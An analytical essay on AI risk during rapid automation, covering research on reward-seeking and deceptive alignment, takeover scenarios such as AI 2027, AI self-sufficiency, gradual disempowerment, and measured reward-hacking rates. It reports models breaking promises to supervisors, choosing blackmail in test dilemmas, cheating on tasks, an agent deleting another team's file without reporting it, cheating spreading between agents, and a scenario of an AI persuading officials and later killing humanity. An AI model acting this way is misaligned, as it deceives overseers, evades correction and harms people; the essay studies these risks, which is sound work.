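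The more useful comparison is between letting AI run most factories as soon as it can and waiting until people can verify its goals. The AI is equally capable in both cases. If the machines add a separate 5 per cent risk of extinction, the chance of survival is 0.95(1 − m), where m is the risk of extinction through AI takeover. If m would be 20 per cent without the machines, they again have to bring it below 15.8 per cent to improve the chance of survival. But they could also raise m, because a deceptive system that runs factories has more means of taking over. If m rose to 25 per cent, the chance of survival would fall from 80 per cent to about 71 per cent. Waiting helps most if research on deception makes progress in the meantime.

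### How far deception is from solved

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that most current language models were pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones. One reason to worry is that a model can behave well for the wrong reasons. It may have learned to do whatever it predicts will earn a high score, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader, which scores the model's work, rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model looks exactly like one that follows their wishes.

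To test whether a model follows its developers or seeks reward, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the second learned the reverse. A model that follows its developers should do what the leadership wants in both cases, while a reward-seeking model should do what the grader wants. Telling a model about the conflict would not have worked as well, because it might recognise a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

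The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

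A test about falsifying regulatory reports gave a similar result. The researchers also tried questions of coding style, where the model had no moral reason to side with anyone. As training went on, it sided more and more with the grader, while its responses to conflicts between other authorities changed little. So it had become more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than simply more obedient.

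*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes tests of the method on models whose tendencies the team already knew. The safety group Redwood Research had trained one model to cheat for reward. On one coding-style question, beliefs about the grader shifted that model's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The team also trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model sided most strongly with the party it had learned to please.

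A model might seek reward for its own sake, or it might be deceptively aligned, seeking reward to avoid modification and so protect some other goal. The method can't tell these apart. The o3 versions also hadn't gone through the safety training that released models normally get, though that training may not remove the problem. If a model is mainly tracking what earns points, training it against bad behaviour might only teach it which behaviour earns points in that setting. Its behaviour in a factory that no grader was watching would still be hard to predict.

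The evidence on how far good behaviour can carry over from training to new situations is more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the AI's ethical reasons for its choice to the examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 per cent.

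The researchers also tried a less direct method, training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas of their own. This produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a further experiment, improvements from training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

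These results are good evidence that models generalize better when they are taught reasons than when they are taught answers. They are much weaker evidence about deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would also stop blackmailing people in tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in a test can be risky, since it may suppress the tested behavior without fixing much of the underlying problem. They consider the alignment of superintelligent AI unsolved, and they don't think their audits are good enough to rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

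A later assessment from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the ethical-advice training, since some training does carry over widely, but developers can't yet reliably predict which training will.

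Lindsey also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A deceptive model might act like an honest one while computing something different, so inspecting its internal activity could in principle reveal what behavioural tests miss. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but it now concentrates on methods that could help within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that catch misbehaviour the model has not put into words. These monitors could catch a good deal of bad behaviour without being a general test for hidden goals.

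The training that makes AI better at engineering might also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 practice tasks are divided equally among 100 types, a trick that works on only one type can earn a reward on 10 tasks, while trying to please the grader could earn one on all 1,000.

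*Teaching Claude Why* found that more varied safety exercises made models behave better, but all of those exercises rewarded the model for avoiding harm. A wider range of engineering tasks would mostly reward it for getting results, so it may not have the same effect.

### Using AI to do the safety research

Perhaps strong engineering could solve the problem of deception too, if AI became as good at alignment research as it is at software. Carlsmith gives automated alignment research an important role in his plan for making AI safe. Anthropic has tried it on a small scale by having Claude run experiments without human help. Claude trained other models to do better on public tests of known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and reduced these failures.

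This is a real success, but on the kind of problem where one would expect AI to do well. Each failure came with a score, so Claude could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. Such tests also measure only deception that somebody has managed to detect, so this trial and error can't fix a hidden goal that never affects the test.

Judging which research is worth doing is more open-ended. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, but both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Their own AI reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, so the agents had plenty of warning that the work was falling short, but they did not find a way to fix it. Safety proposals may be even harder to judge, because even human experts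 could be wrong about which ones would work.

Poor judgement would waste much of the benefit of having AI produce ideas quickly. Suppose that 10 out of 100 proposals would work, and that a judge classifies each one correctly 60 per cent of the time. The judge would approve 6 good proposals and 36 bad ones. A judge who was right 80 per cent of the time would approve 8 good ones and 18 bad ones. In most engineering, the bad proposals would fail when someone tried them, but a bad method for detecting deception might appear to work, because people could take its failure to find deception as a sign that there was none. If the judge were itself an AI with hidden goals, it could favour methods that would not expose them.

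One way around this is to turn parts of the problem into tasks with known answers. Researchers can give a model a hidden goal and then score an AI researcher on whether it finds the goal. Højmark and colleagues did a version of this when they tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. AI could improve quickly on such tasks. The main doubt is whether planted goals are similar enough to goals that arise by accident in training, especially in a system more capable than the ones researchers practised on. AI could therefore speed up a large part of alignment research, but people would still have to decide whether the tests measured the right thing.

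### Proofs and computing power

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program always meets a written specification. AI that is strong at mathematics could make such proofs much easier to produce. It could prove, for example, that a crane's control software will never lift more than a set weight, or that a factory's software will never start a production run without a signed approval. These guarantees would hold whatever the goals of the AI in charge, provided that the equipment worked as the proof assumed and that nobody found a way around the software.

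Proofs of this kind could limit what a deceptive system can do, but they wouldn't show whether it was deceptive. To show that, someone would have to define honest motives mathematically and connect the definition to the billions of numbers inside a model, which nobody knows how to do. Writing such a definition is open-ended work, so AI that is excellent at proofs might still be little help with it.

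More computing power would help catch a deceptive system if the system sometimes revealed its deception during tests. If the chance of this is p in each test, about 3/p tests give a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. That means about 3,000 tests for a system that reveals its deception once in a thousand tests, and 3 million for one that does so once in a million. Cheap computing could make even 3 million tests practical, but it would not help against a system that could always recognise a test.

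The experiments show mixed results from extra computing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, more training text cut misbehaviour from about 3 to 1 per cent, but more reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to its graders. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents left more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have saved their papers.

Cheaper chips would also make powerful AI easier to build. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought faster progress in hardware was probably bad on balance. Developers could use brute force to build systems they understood less well, and small projects with less concern for safety would have a better chance of competing. Limiting an AI's access to hardware would also be harder. An industrial explosion that mass-produced chips would have all these effects, and its benefits for safety would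 depend on researchers having useful tests to run on the chips.

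## What changes when machines no longer need people

A deceptive AI system could pass every test and still depend on the people it was deceiving, because people run its power stations and make its chips. Governments and companies depend on people too, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power over them even without a vote. Abundant machines could end both kinds of dependence, so that an AI could survive human extinction and a government would have less reason to listen to its people.

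### Why killing everyone would be suicide today

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a highly capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that the AI would also lose such a conflict.

AI systems run on electricity, and people operate the power plants and make the spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few companies at each step and much of the know-how in their engineers' heads. If all these people died, the power would fail and nobody would make new chips. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have to wait until machines could do all this work before wiping out humanity in a takeover.

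A very clever AI might expect to learn the jobs it still needed people for after everyone was dead. AI Impacts answers that the AI would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tested. It could test them beforehand, but people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would notice hidden goals. This answer works for today's economy but is weak for an industrial explosion, because people would then be asking AI to run the chip factories and would welcome its success. A deceptive system could therefore prepare in the open.

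The argument also holds only if the AI cares about the future. An AI with only short-term goals might not mind destroying itself, although it would also have less reason to seize power. And a terrorist could use AI to try to kill everyone without caring what happened to the AI afterwards. Dependence on human workers doesn't reduce that danger, which is part of b, the risk from causes other than war and takeover.

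One reader objected that AI Impacts had missed obvious partial solutions because it had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view. For example, an AI with spare chips and a few automated power plants might keep some copies of itself running for years while it learned to make more chips. This would be a gamble, because Lee thinks restarting the chip industry without its experts could take decades, and the spare chips might not last that long. A patient AI would wait, but an AI might take the risk if it expected people to shut it down soon.

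### How many people an AI needs

In a January 2026 post, Cotra set a high bar for self-sufficient AI. The AI, together with its chips, factories, power supply and robots, would have to be able to copy itself indefinitely without people. Intelligence alone would not be enough, because if people still maintained the power plants by hand, an AI that could do the job with robots might not get the robots in place before the power failed.

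Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years and might do so within five, far sooner than Lee expects. This is partly because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. That delay seems too short. In Binder's model, the number of robots takes about four years to pass 20 million even with heavy investment, and Cotra herself guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

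An AI could cause human extinction without meeting all of Cotra's definition, which includes finding new raw materials, inventing new technology and growing until it reaches physical limits. An AI that could only keep itself going for a few decades might reasonably expect to work out the rest later. Cotra also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining people are replaceable, so people might not know when they had lost the protection of being needed.

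She suggests tracking weaker milestones, such as how many people an AI population needs and whether they need any expertise. In their debate, Cotra and Lee both expect AI to be able to direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces well before robots can replace them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more earlier, if people would put up with it. Cotra can imagine an AI civilisation with millions of robots and only thousands of people, but Lee thinks it would take far more people, because the last 1 per cent of the work is scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world.

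An AI's dependence on people protects only the people it needs. Thirty million workers would be fewer than one in 250 of the people alive today. Those workers would need farmers and doctors, and they might refuse to work if their families were in danger, so the AI would need to keep several times that many people alive. But it could still let most of humanity die and keep its workforce. Humanity would survive in the strict sense, but this would be by far the worst disaster in its history.

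The fewer people an AI needs, the more dangerous it becomes. Cotra points out that an AI that needs only hundreds or thousands of people might find them by threatening some and recruiting willing helpers. The last step to self-sufficiency could then be quick because, as Lee says, an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

Robots may not be the only way for AI to do without people. Cotra thinks a superintelligent system could direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. If Cotra is right, we could get no warning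 from counting robots. But nobody has shown that such machines are feasible, so the number of robots is the better guide for now.

### Taking control while people still do the work

The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI needs robots only if it wants to go on existing in a world without people. Without robots, it could still kill everyone and itself, or rule by making people work for it.

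Cotra accepts that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical jobs. Human dictators show that this kind of rule is possible. They couldn't run even a power station alone, and they depend on millions of people who could in principle stop work together. An AI could also pay people, who might never learn who employed them.

The best-known story of such a takeover is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Near the end of 2027, a deceptive AI could attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it makes itself indispensable to officials instead. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same case about America to Chinese leaders. Both countries set up special economic zones in which AI plans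 everything and directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the two countries replace their AI systems with a joint one, which secretly serves the goals of both old systems. Most people no longer have useful work, but they live in luxury. The AI kills them in mid-2030, when they have become an obstacle to its expansion. According to a summary of AI 2027, this happens "once a sufficient number of robots have been built".

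If AI depended on 30 million workers and each robot worked three times as many hours as a person, roughly 10 million robots might be enough to replace them. At a million robots a month, that would take ten months, provided the robots were in the right places and had the right skills. The scenario's AI waits longer to be sure of winning.

This timeline is very fast. If production doubled again in 2029, the total would pass 20 million about two years after the build-up began, which is half the time it takes in Binder's model. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the story as one of many possible futures, and most of them expected the key advances in AI to come somewhat later than 2027. The order of events matters more than the dates. In the story, people probably lose their last chance to keep control in December 2027, about two and a half years before they die. At that point they still do nearly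 all the physical work. The AI wins control by persuasion, and the robots later make it possible for it to kill everyone.

People could lose the ability to switch AI off even if no AI was working against them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people can come to depend on AI. Companies and armies hand over more work to AI to keep up with their rivals, and people forget how to do that work. Eventually, switching off the AI would be as disruptive as switching off the electricity grid. The AI would also need people, but only until robots could replace them, while people might go on needing the AI.

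Dependence therefore does much more to prevent extinction than to prevent takeover. It may discourage an early coup, as it does in *AI 2027*, but it mostly gives people time to regain control. Let t be the chance that AI takes control, k the chance that it would then kill everyone as soon as it could do without them, and q the chance that people regain control before that point. The risk of extinction through takeover is

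m = tk(1 − q)

If t is 20 per cent and k is one half, m is 10 per cent for an AI that is self-sufficient from the start, because people have no time to regain control. If the AI must instead wait for its robots, and people have a 10 per cent chance of regaining control in each year of waiting, a two-year wait reduces m to 8.1 per cent and a ten-year wait reduces it to 3.5 per cent. By shortening the wait, abundant machines could raise the risk of extinction considerably without making takeover more likely. The benefit of waiting is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since an AI in power would use the time to weaken its opponents.

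### Why rulers have needed their people

Governments have long depended on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of European states to war. Rulers needed money and recruits to fight wars, so they had to bargain with the people who could supply them. In return, subjects gained parliaments, legal rights and eventually public services. Taxation still works this way to some extent. According to *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), governments that need tax revenue have stronger reasons to make concessions to taxpayers.

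Military technology has previously changed whom rulers need. Modern rifles made ordinary people more useful to the state in nineteenth-century Japan, where peasant conscripts armed with them made the samurai, a hereditary class of highly skilled swordsmen, militarily obsolete. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses the samurai as an example of a class whose place in society quickly disappeared. Autonomous weapons could make ordinary people less useful to the state than they have been for centuries.

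Soldiers can also refuse orders. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. Soldiers are not a reliable protection, since Chinese troops had fired on protesters in Beijing two years earlier. But a ruler with obedient machines would not have to worry, as a ruler who depends on soldiers does, about whether such an order will be carried out. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* makes a similar point about companies and public institutions, where employees may refuse unethical tasks or alert the public. A fully automated company would have no employees who could do these things.

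People would lose this influence gradually. Palladium's *War by Other Means* describes a trend in which machines do more of the fighting while people move into maintenance and training. For some years, technicians who repair drones might have the influence that soldiers have now. They would lose that influence once robots could do the repairs.

Binder writes that the state's need for taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability, and that people could become as unnecessary to the state as horses became after the invention of the engine. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and often do. He argues that full automation could put the rulers of every state in the same position.

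### What happened in oil states

Evidence from oil states moderately supports Binder's argument. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. An oil-rich ruler can keep taxes low, pay for loyal security forces and buy off opponents.

Comparing oil-rich countries with others can mislead, though, because they may differ in other ways. A badly governed country might depend on oil because its other industries have failed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore tracked each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

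Andersen and Ross replied that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Many governments then took over their oil industries, and from about 1980 oil-rich autocracies were clearly less likely to become democracies. If this is right, rulers gain independence from their people when they control the income themselves. It would then matter a great deal whether the robot factories belonged to the government, to a few companies it taxed, or to millions of shareholders.

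Oil wealth seems more likely to keep a dictatorship in power than to bring down a democracy. Norway was a firmly established democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. This suggests that countries with strong institutions could keep them during an industrial explosion. But even an oil state needs human police, soldiers and civil servants, and Norwegians still pay tax on their wages. Full automation would end the state's reliance on people's work and taxes, so the experience of oil states may understate the danger to democracy.

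Oil wealth can also keep people comfortable without giving them a say in government. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, rulers have shared a good deal of the wealth, including by funding free schools and hospitals, while giving up very little power. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, groups both countries with Venezuela as states with little incentive to look after their citizens. It describes most of those citizens as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. If AI-run economies followed the pattern of those two countries, most people would be disempowered but quite safe from starvation.

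### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond governments. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work and thought. If AI did that work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases would count for less too. This could happen without any AI seizing power or even wanting it. Losses in one area could also spread to others. For example, companies that earned most of their money from machine-run firms could use it to influence laws and public opinion.

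Retired people are a partial counterexample. They neither work nor fight, but they vote, and rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare. Votes can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to retire too, and no country has tested whether voting would be enough if nobody worked.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson, who also co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, objects that people could keep their wealth after losing their wages. People own companies and machines, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax away more than half of it. Wealth would probably end up with a small number of owners, but they would be human. The leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about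 to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that a future in which well-aligned AI still leaves every human powerless is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody would be in charge, but it is much less reassuring for people who would not be in charge themselves. Ownership is worth something only while a state enforces it, and people without wages would have nothing to fall back on if the state stopped. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he sets neither the taxes nor the spending. But British kings noticed when they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against one and drove another out, which suggests that rulers resist when they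 see this happening.

Davidson also gives the most convincing story he can of how everyone could lose power, though he finds it much more plausible that some people would keep it. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and fall behind. This requires AI aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to tell people what they need to hear. Davidson doubts that this partial alignment would last, because people would set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem. He may be too confident, because models already learn to please whoever grades them, and AI has so far been much better at research with measurable results than at deciding which research is worth doing.

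*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on other grounds, including their assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who saw their jobs and political influence disappearing might strike, riot or vote for strict limits on AI while the economy still needed them. Davidson also expects a slow loss of power to leave more time for a response than a sudden takeover would.

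### Comfortable, powerless or dead

Most of these dangers concern disempowerment rather than survival. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. If a few hundred owners controlled all the machines, humanity as a whole would still be making decisions, but nearly everyone would have lost the ability to take part. It makes sense to count that as disempowerment too if nobody else has a realistic way to regain influence.

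Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long without power. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could die out. At first, people might be rich in absolute terms while their share of the economy shrank. Later, machine-run companies might outbid them for land, energy and other necessities, until people could no longer afford to live.

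Economic growth makes this less likely than it sounds. After seven doublings, American output would be 128 times as large. Today's consumption, about four-fifths of present output, would be about 0.6 per cent of that. Owners or officials who cared even slightly about other people could easily support them. Land is harder to share because factories can't make more of it, and a machine economy that covered farmland or polluted the air could kill people without anyone intending it. But for everyone to die this way, the people and AI systems in charge would have to keep refusing to spare even a very small part of what they had.

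In an extreme case that Carvalho considers unlikely, the rich might see no reason for the rest of humanity to exist once robots could provide everything the rich wanted. That alone would not give them a reason to kill people, and history's worst rulers have usually needed some fear or hatred as well. Even if the rich did kill everyone else, they would survive, so humanity would not be extinct. S, the probability that humanity avoids extinction, therefore captures little of what most people care about.

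Replacing human soldiers with machines could still raise m, the risk of extinction through takeover. A ruler might do this to be more secure, since they would no longer depend on the army's loyalty, but they would then depend completely on the AI that controlled the machines. If that AI were deceptively aligned, the ruler would have given it an army and removed the people who might have refused its orders.

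People will have more power to prevent all this before full automation than after it. *Position* urges governments to pass taxes on AI while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. *Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on the same problem, recommends giving ordinary people control of their own AI systems and making institutions more democratic. A good time for such measures may be the early construction boom. Binder thinks it could draw more people into factories, so workers might have unusual bargaining power for a few years just before they lose most of it.

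## Keeping control of machines that keep doubling

A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines, or a firm that replaced its whole workforce, would need some way to correct the machines when they went wrong. This could be hard because the machines multiply too fast for people to keep up, or because they act without permission. Either problem can occur without the other, since a factory could copy itself quickly and still need an order for every copy, and an AI system could act freely without building anything. If machines double every one to three years, acting without permission is probably the bigger problem, and speed matters mainly because it makes a long-hidden fault much worse.

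### How far a fault can spread

Suppose that a new type of robot has a dangerous fault, that people take a time D to find and correct it, and that the stock of machines doubles every T. If the faulty robots multiply as fast as everything else, their number grows before the correction by a factor of

2^(D/T)

| Time to find and correct the fault | Doubling time of six years | Doubling time of one year | Doubling time of one month |
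|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.01 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.06 | 1.41 | 64 |
| 2 years | 1.26 | 4 | 16.8 million |

If the number of machines doubles every year, a fault that takes six months to correct will spread to 41 per cent more machines in that time. A recall would cost more but would still be possible. With monthly doubling, the fault would end up in 64 times as many machines, making a recall much harder, though industry could grow that fast only with much better technology. The spread depends on the ratio of correction time to doubling time, so faster growth would do no harm if faults were found and corrected proportionally faster. Robots could do much of the inspecting, but they couldn't speed up the discovery of a fault that appears only after years of wear.

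Fast growth also means that most machines have been in use for only a short time. If the number of machines doubles at a steady rate, at least half of them are younger than one doubling time. If that time is one year, at most one machine in 32 is more than five years old. A part that fails after five years could therefore be in every machine by the time the oldest 3 per cent begin to break down.

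Being able to stop production before understanding what is wrong helps a great deal. Suppose the machines double in number every month, and people notice a fault after two months and need another four to correct it. The number of faulty machines will have grown 4-fold if the factories stop as soon as someone notices the fault, but 64-fold if they keep copying until it is corrected.

Hidden goals are the worst case, because a deceptive system would try to avoid detection for as long as possible. If it went undetected for five years while the machines under its control doubled every year, it would end up with 32 times as many. A doubling time that is manageable for ordinary defects could be very dangerous when a system has hidden goals.

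### Faults that help machines multiply

Some faults might make a machine multiply faster. A line of robots that skipped its safety checks, for example, could build copies sooner than its competitors. If the faulty line doubles every F years and the rest every R years, the ratio of faulty to sound machines grows over t years by a factor of

2^(t(1/F − 1/R))

A faulty line that starts as 1 per cent of the stock reaches half once its size relative to the rest has grown 99-fold. If the faulty line doubles every 0.8 years and the rest every year, that takes about 26 years. Growth would almost certainly hit some limit before then, because the number of sound machines would have to grow by a factor of tens of millions. If the faulty line instead doubles every half year, it takes less than seven years.

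So if a faulty line of machines reproduces only slightly faster than the rest, people have plenty of time to notice it and stop making it. But the calculation covers only faults that spread when faulty machines build more like themselves. A fault could also spread if other firms copied a design that seemed profitable. And a faulty line might do great harm long before it made up half the stock, for instance if it ran the power grid.

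Shared software is a bigger omission. If all robots ran on the same AI model, every robot would have the model's faults from the first day, and a bad update could give them all a new one within hours. A good update could remove a known fault just as quickly, so shared software makes ordinary errors easier to correct. Shared software is most dangerous when the fault is a hidden goal, because every copy could act on it at the same moment.

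### What cheating rates say about large fleets

Some of the best current figures on how often AI systems misbehave come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests runs 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios and measures how often each model reward hacks, or cheats to complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent.

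Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, cheating in 62.8 per cent of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, so developers seem able to reduce cheating. The estimates are rough, though, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5.

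Even the lowest rate would mean a lot of cheating in a large fleet. If a million robots each did one task a day that was as tempting as the test scenarios, a rate of 0.8 per cent would produce 8,000 cases of cheating a day. After the fleet doubled ten times, there would be about 8 million a day.

AI agents might cheat much less often in real work than in tests, or more often, and measured rates vary enormously with the method. Earlier audits of AI agents on cybersecurity exercises found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found it in 37.1 per cent of successful runs. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating across all runs from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but made four of the 22 models cheat more. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own counts as lower bounds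 because its AI monitor may miss some cheating.

A rate also leaves out how much harm each failure does. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79 per cent of them as causing no damage or a minor loss, and 3.4 per cent as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't yield a failure rate, because people don't report the jobs that go well. Most failures today evidently do little harm. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

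### Failing together

Thousands of robots that each cut a corner on a different job would be an expensive nuisance. They would threaten humanity's survival only if a great many failed at once and in the same direction, and we can't tell from an average failure rate whether that would happen. If a million robots fail independently at a rate of 0.8 per cent a day, almost every day will have within a few hundred of 8,000 failures. If they all react in the same way to the same rare situation, the same average rate might mean 124 days with no failures and then a day on which all million fail. A test that runs one robot at a time would give both fleets the same score.

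Most fleets would be somewhere in between. If p is the failure rate, n the number of robots and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the share that fails is

√(p(1 − p)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n))

This comes to about 90 robots in a million with no correlation, and about 28,000 with a correlation of just 0.1. A larger fleet hardly reduces the second figure as a share of the total, because extra robots don't average out an error they share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point about banks. Hundreds of agents that share one model could together do more damage than the bank can tolerate, even if each agent seems acceptable when judged alone.

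Buying AI from several companies would give only limited protection, because their models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer did so more than 99 per cent of the time, though the two models have no publicly known connection. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

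Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. Part of this is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, shared errors weaken any plan to have one AI check another. If two inspectors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous flaws and their errors are independent, 1 per cent of flaws get past both, but if the second misses half of what the first missed, 5 per cent do.

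Developers can choose models that differ more from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models produce their answers and used this to pick teams of five. When the teams voted, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable teams. That improvement is useful, but the models' errors are still far from independent. All of these experiments concern mistakes, and nobody has answered the separate question of whether models with similar training would share a hidden goal.

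### Bad behaviour that spreads

Agents that work together can also learn bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, so they could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Its agents cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone, and 94 per cent of the time after they saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

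An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater in each, and the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, although the cheaters made no copies of themselves. Bad behaviour can therefore spread far faster than a calculation based on reproduction would suggest, and tests of single agents can badly underestimate it.

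The cheating didn't spread everywhere. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also worked well if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, two warnings reduced cheats from 61 to 2 out of 80. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

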